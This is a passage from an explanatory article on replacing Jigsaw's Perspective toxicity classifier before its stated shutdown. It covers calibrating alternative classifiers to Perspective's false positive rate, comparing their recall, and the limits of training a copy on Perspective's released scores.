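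Perspective's remaining users need such a set urgently, because Perspective closes on 31 December 2026 and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration. Jigsaw points out that Perspective inspired various other tools, but a score of 0.8 from one of them may not mean the same as 0.8 from Perspective. To choose a replacement, a site can run the candidates on its own labelled comments, set each one's threshold to give the same false positive rate as Perspective, and compare their recall, both overall and for each form of abuse.

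The comparison with Perspective is possible only while the service is running, so a site should save Perspective's scores for its validation set before the end of the year. A survey of papers on Perspective has released the model's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so others can continue to study it, but these texts are a poor substitute for a site's own comments. A developer could also train a replacement to reproduce the released scores, but this would copy Perspective's mistakes, including its tendency to flag people who quote abuse to object to it.
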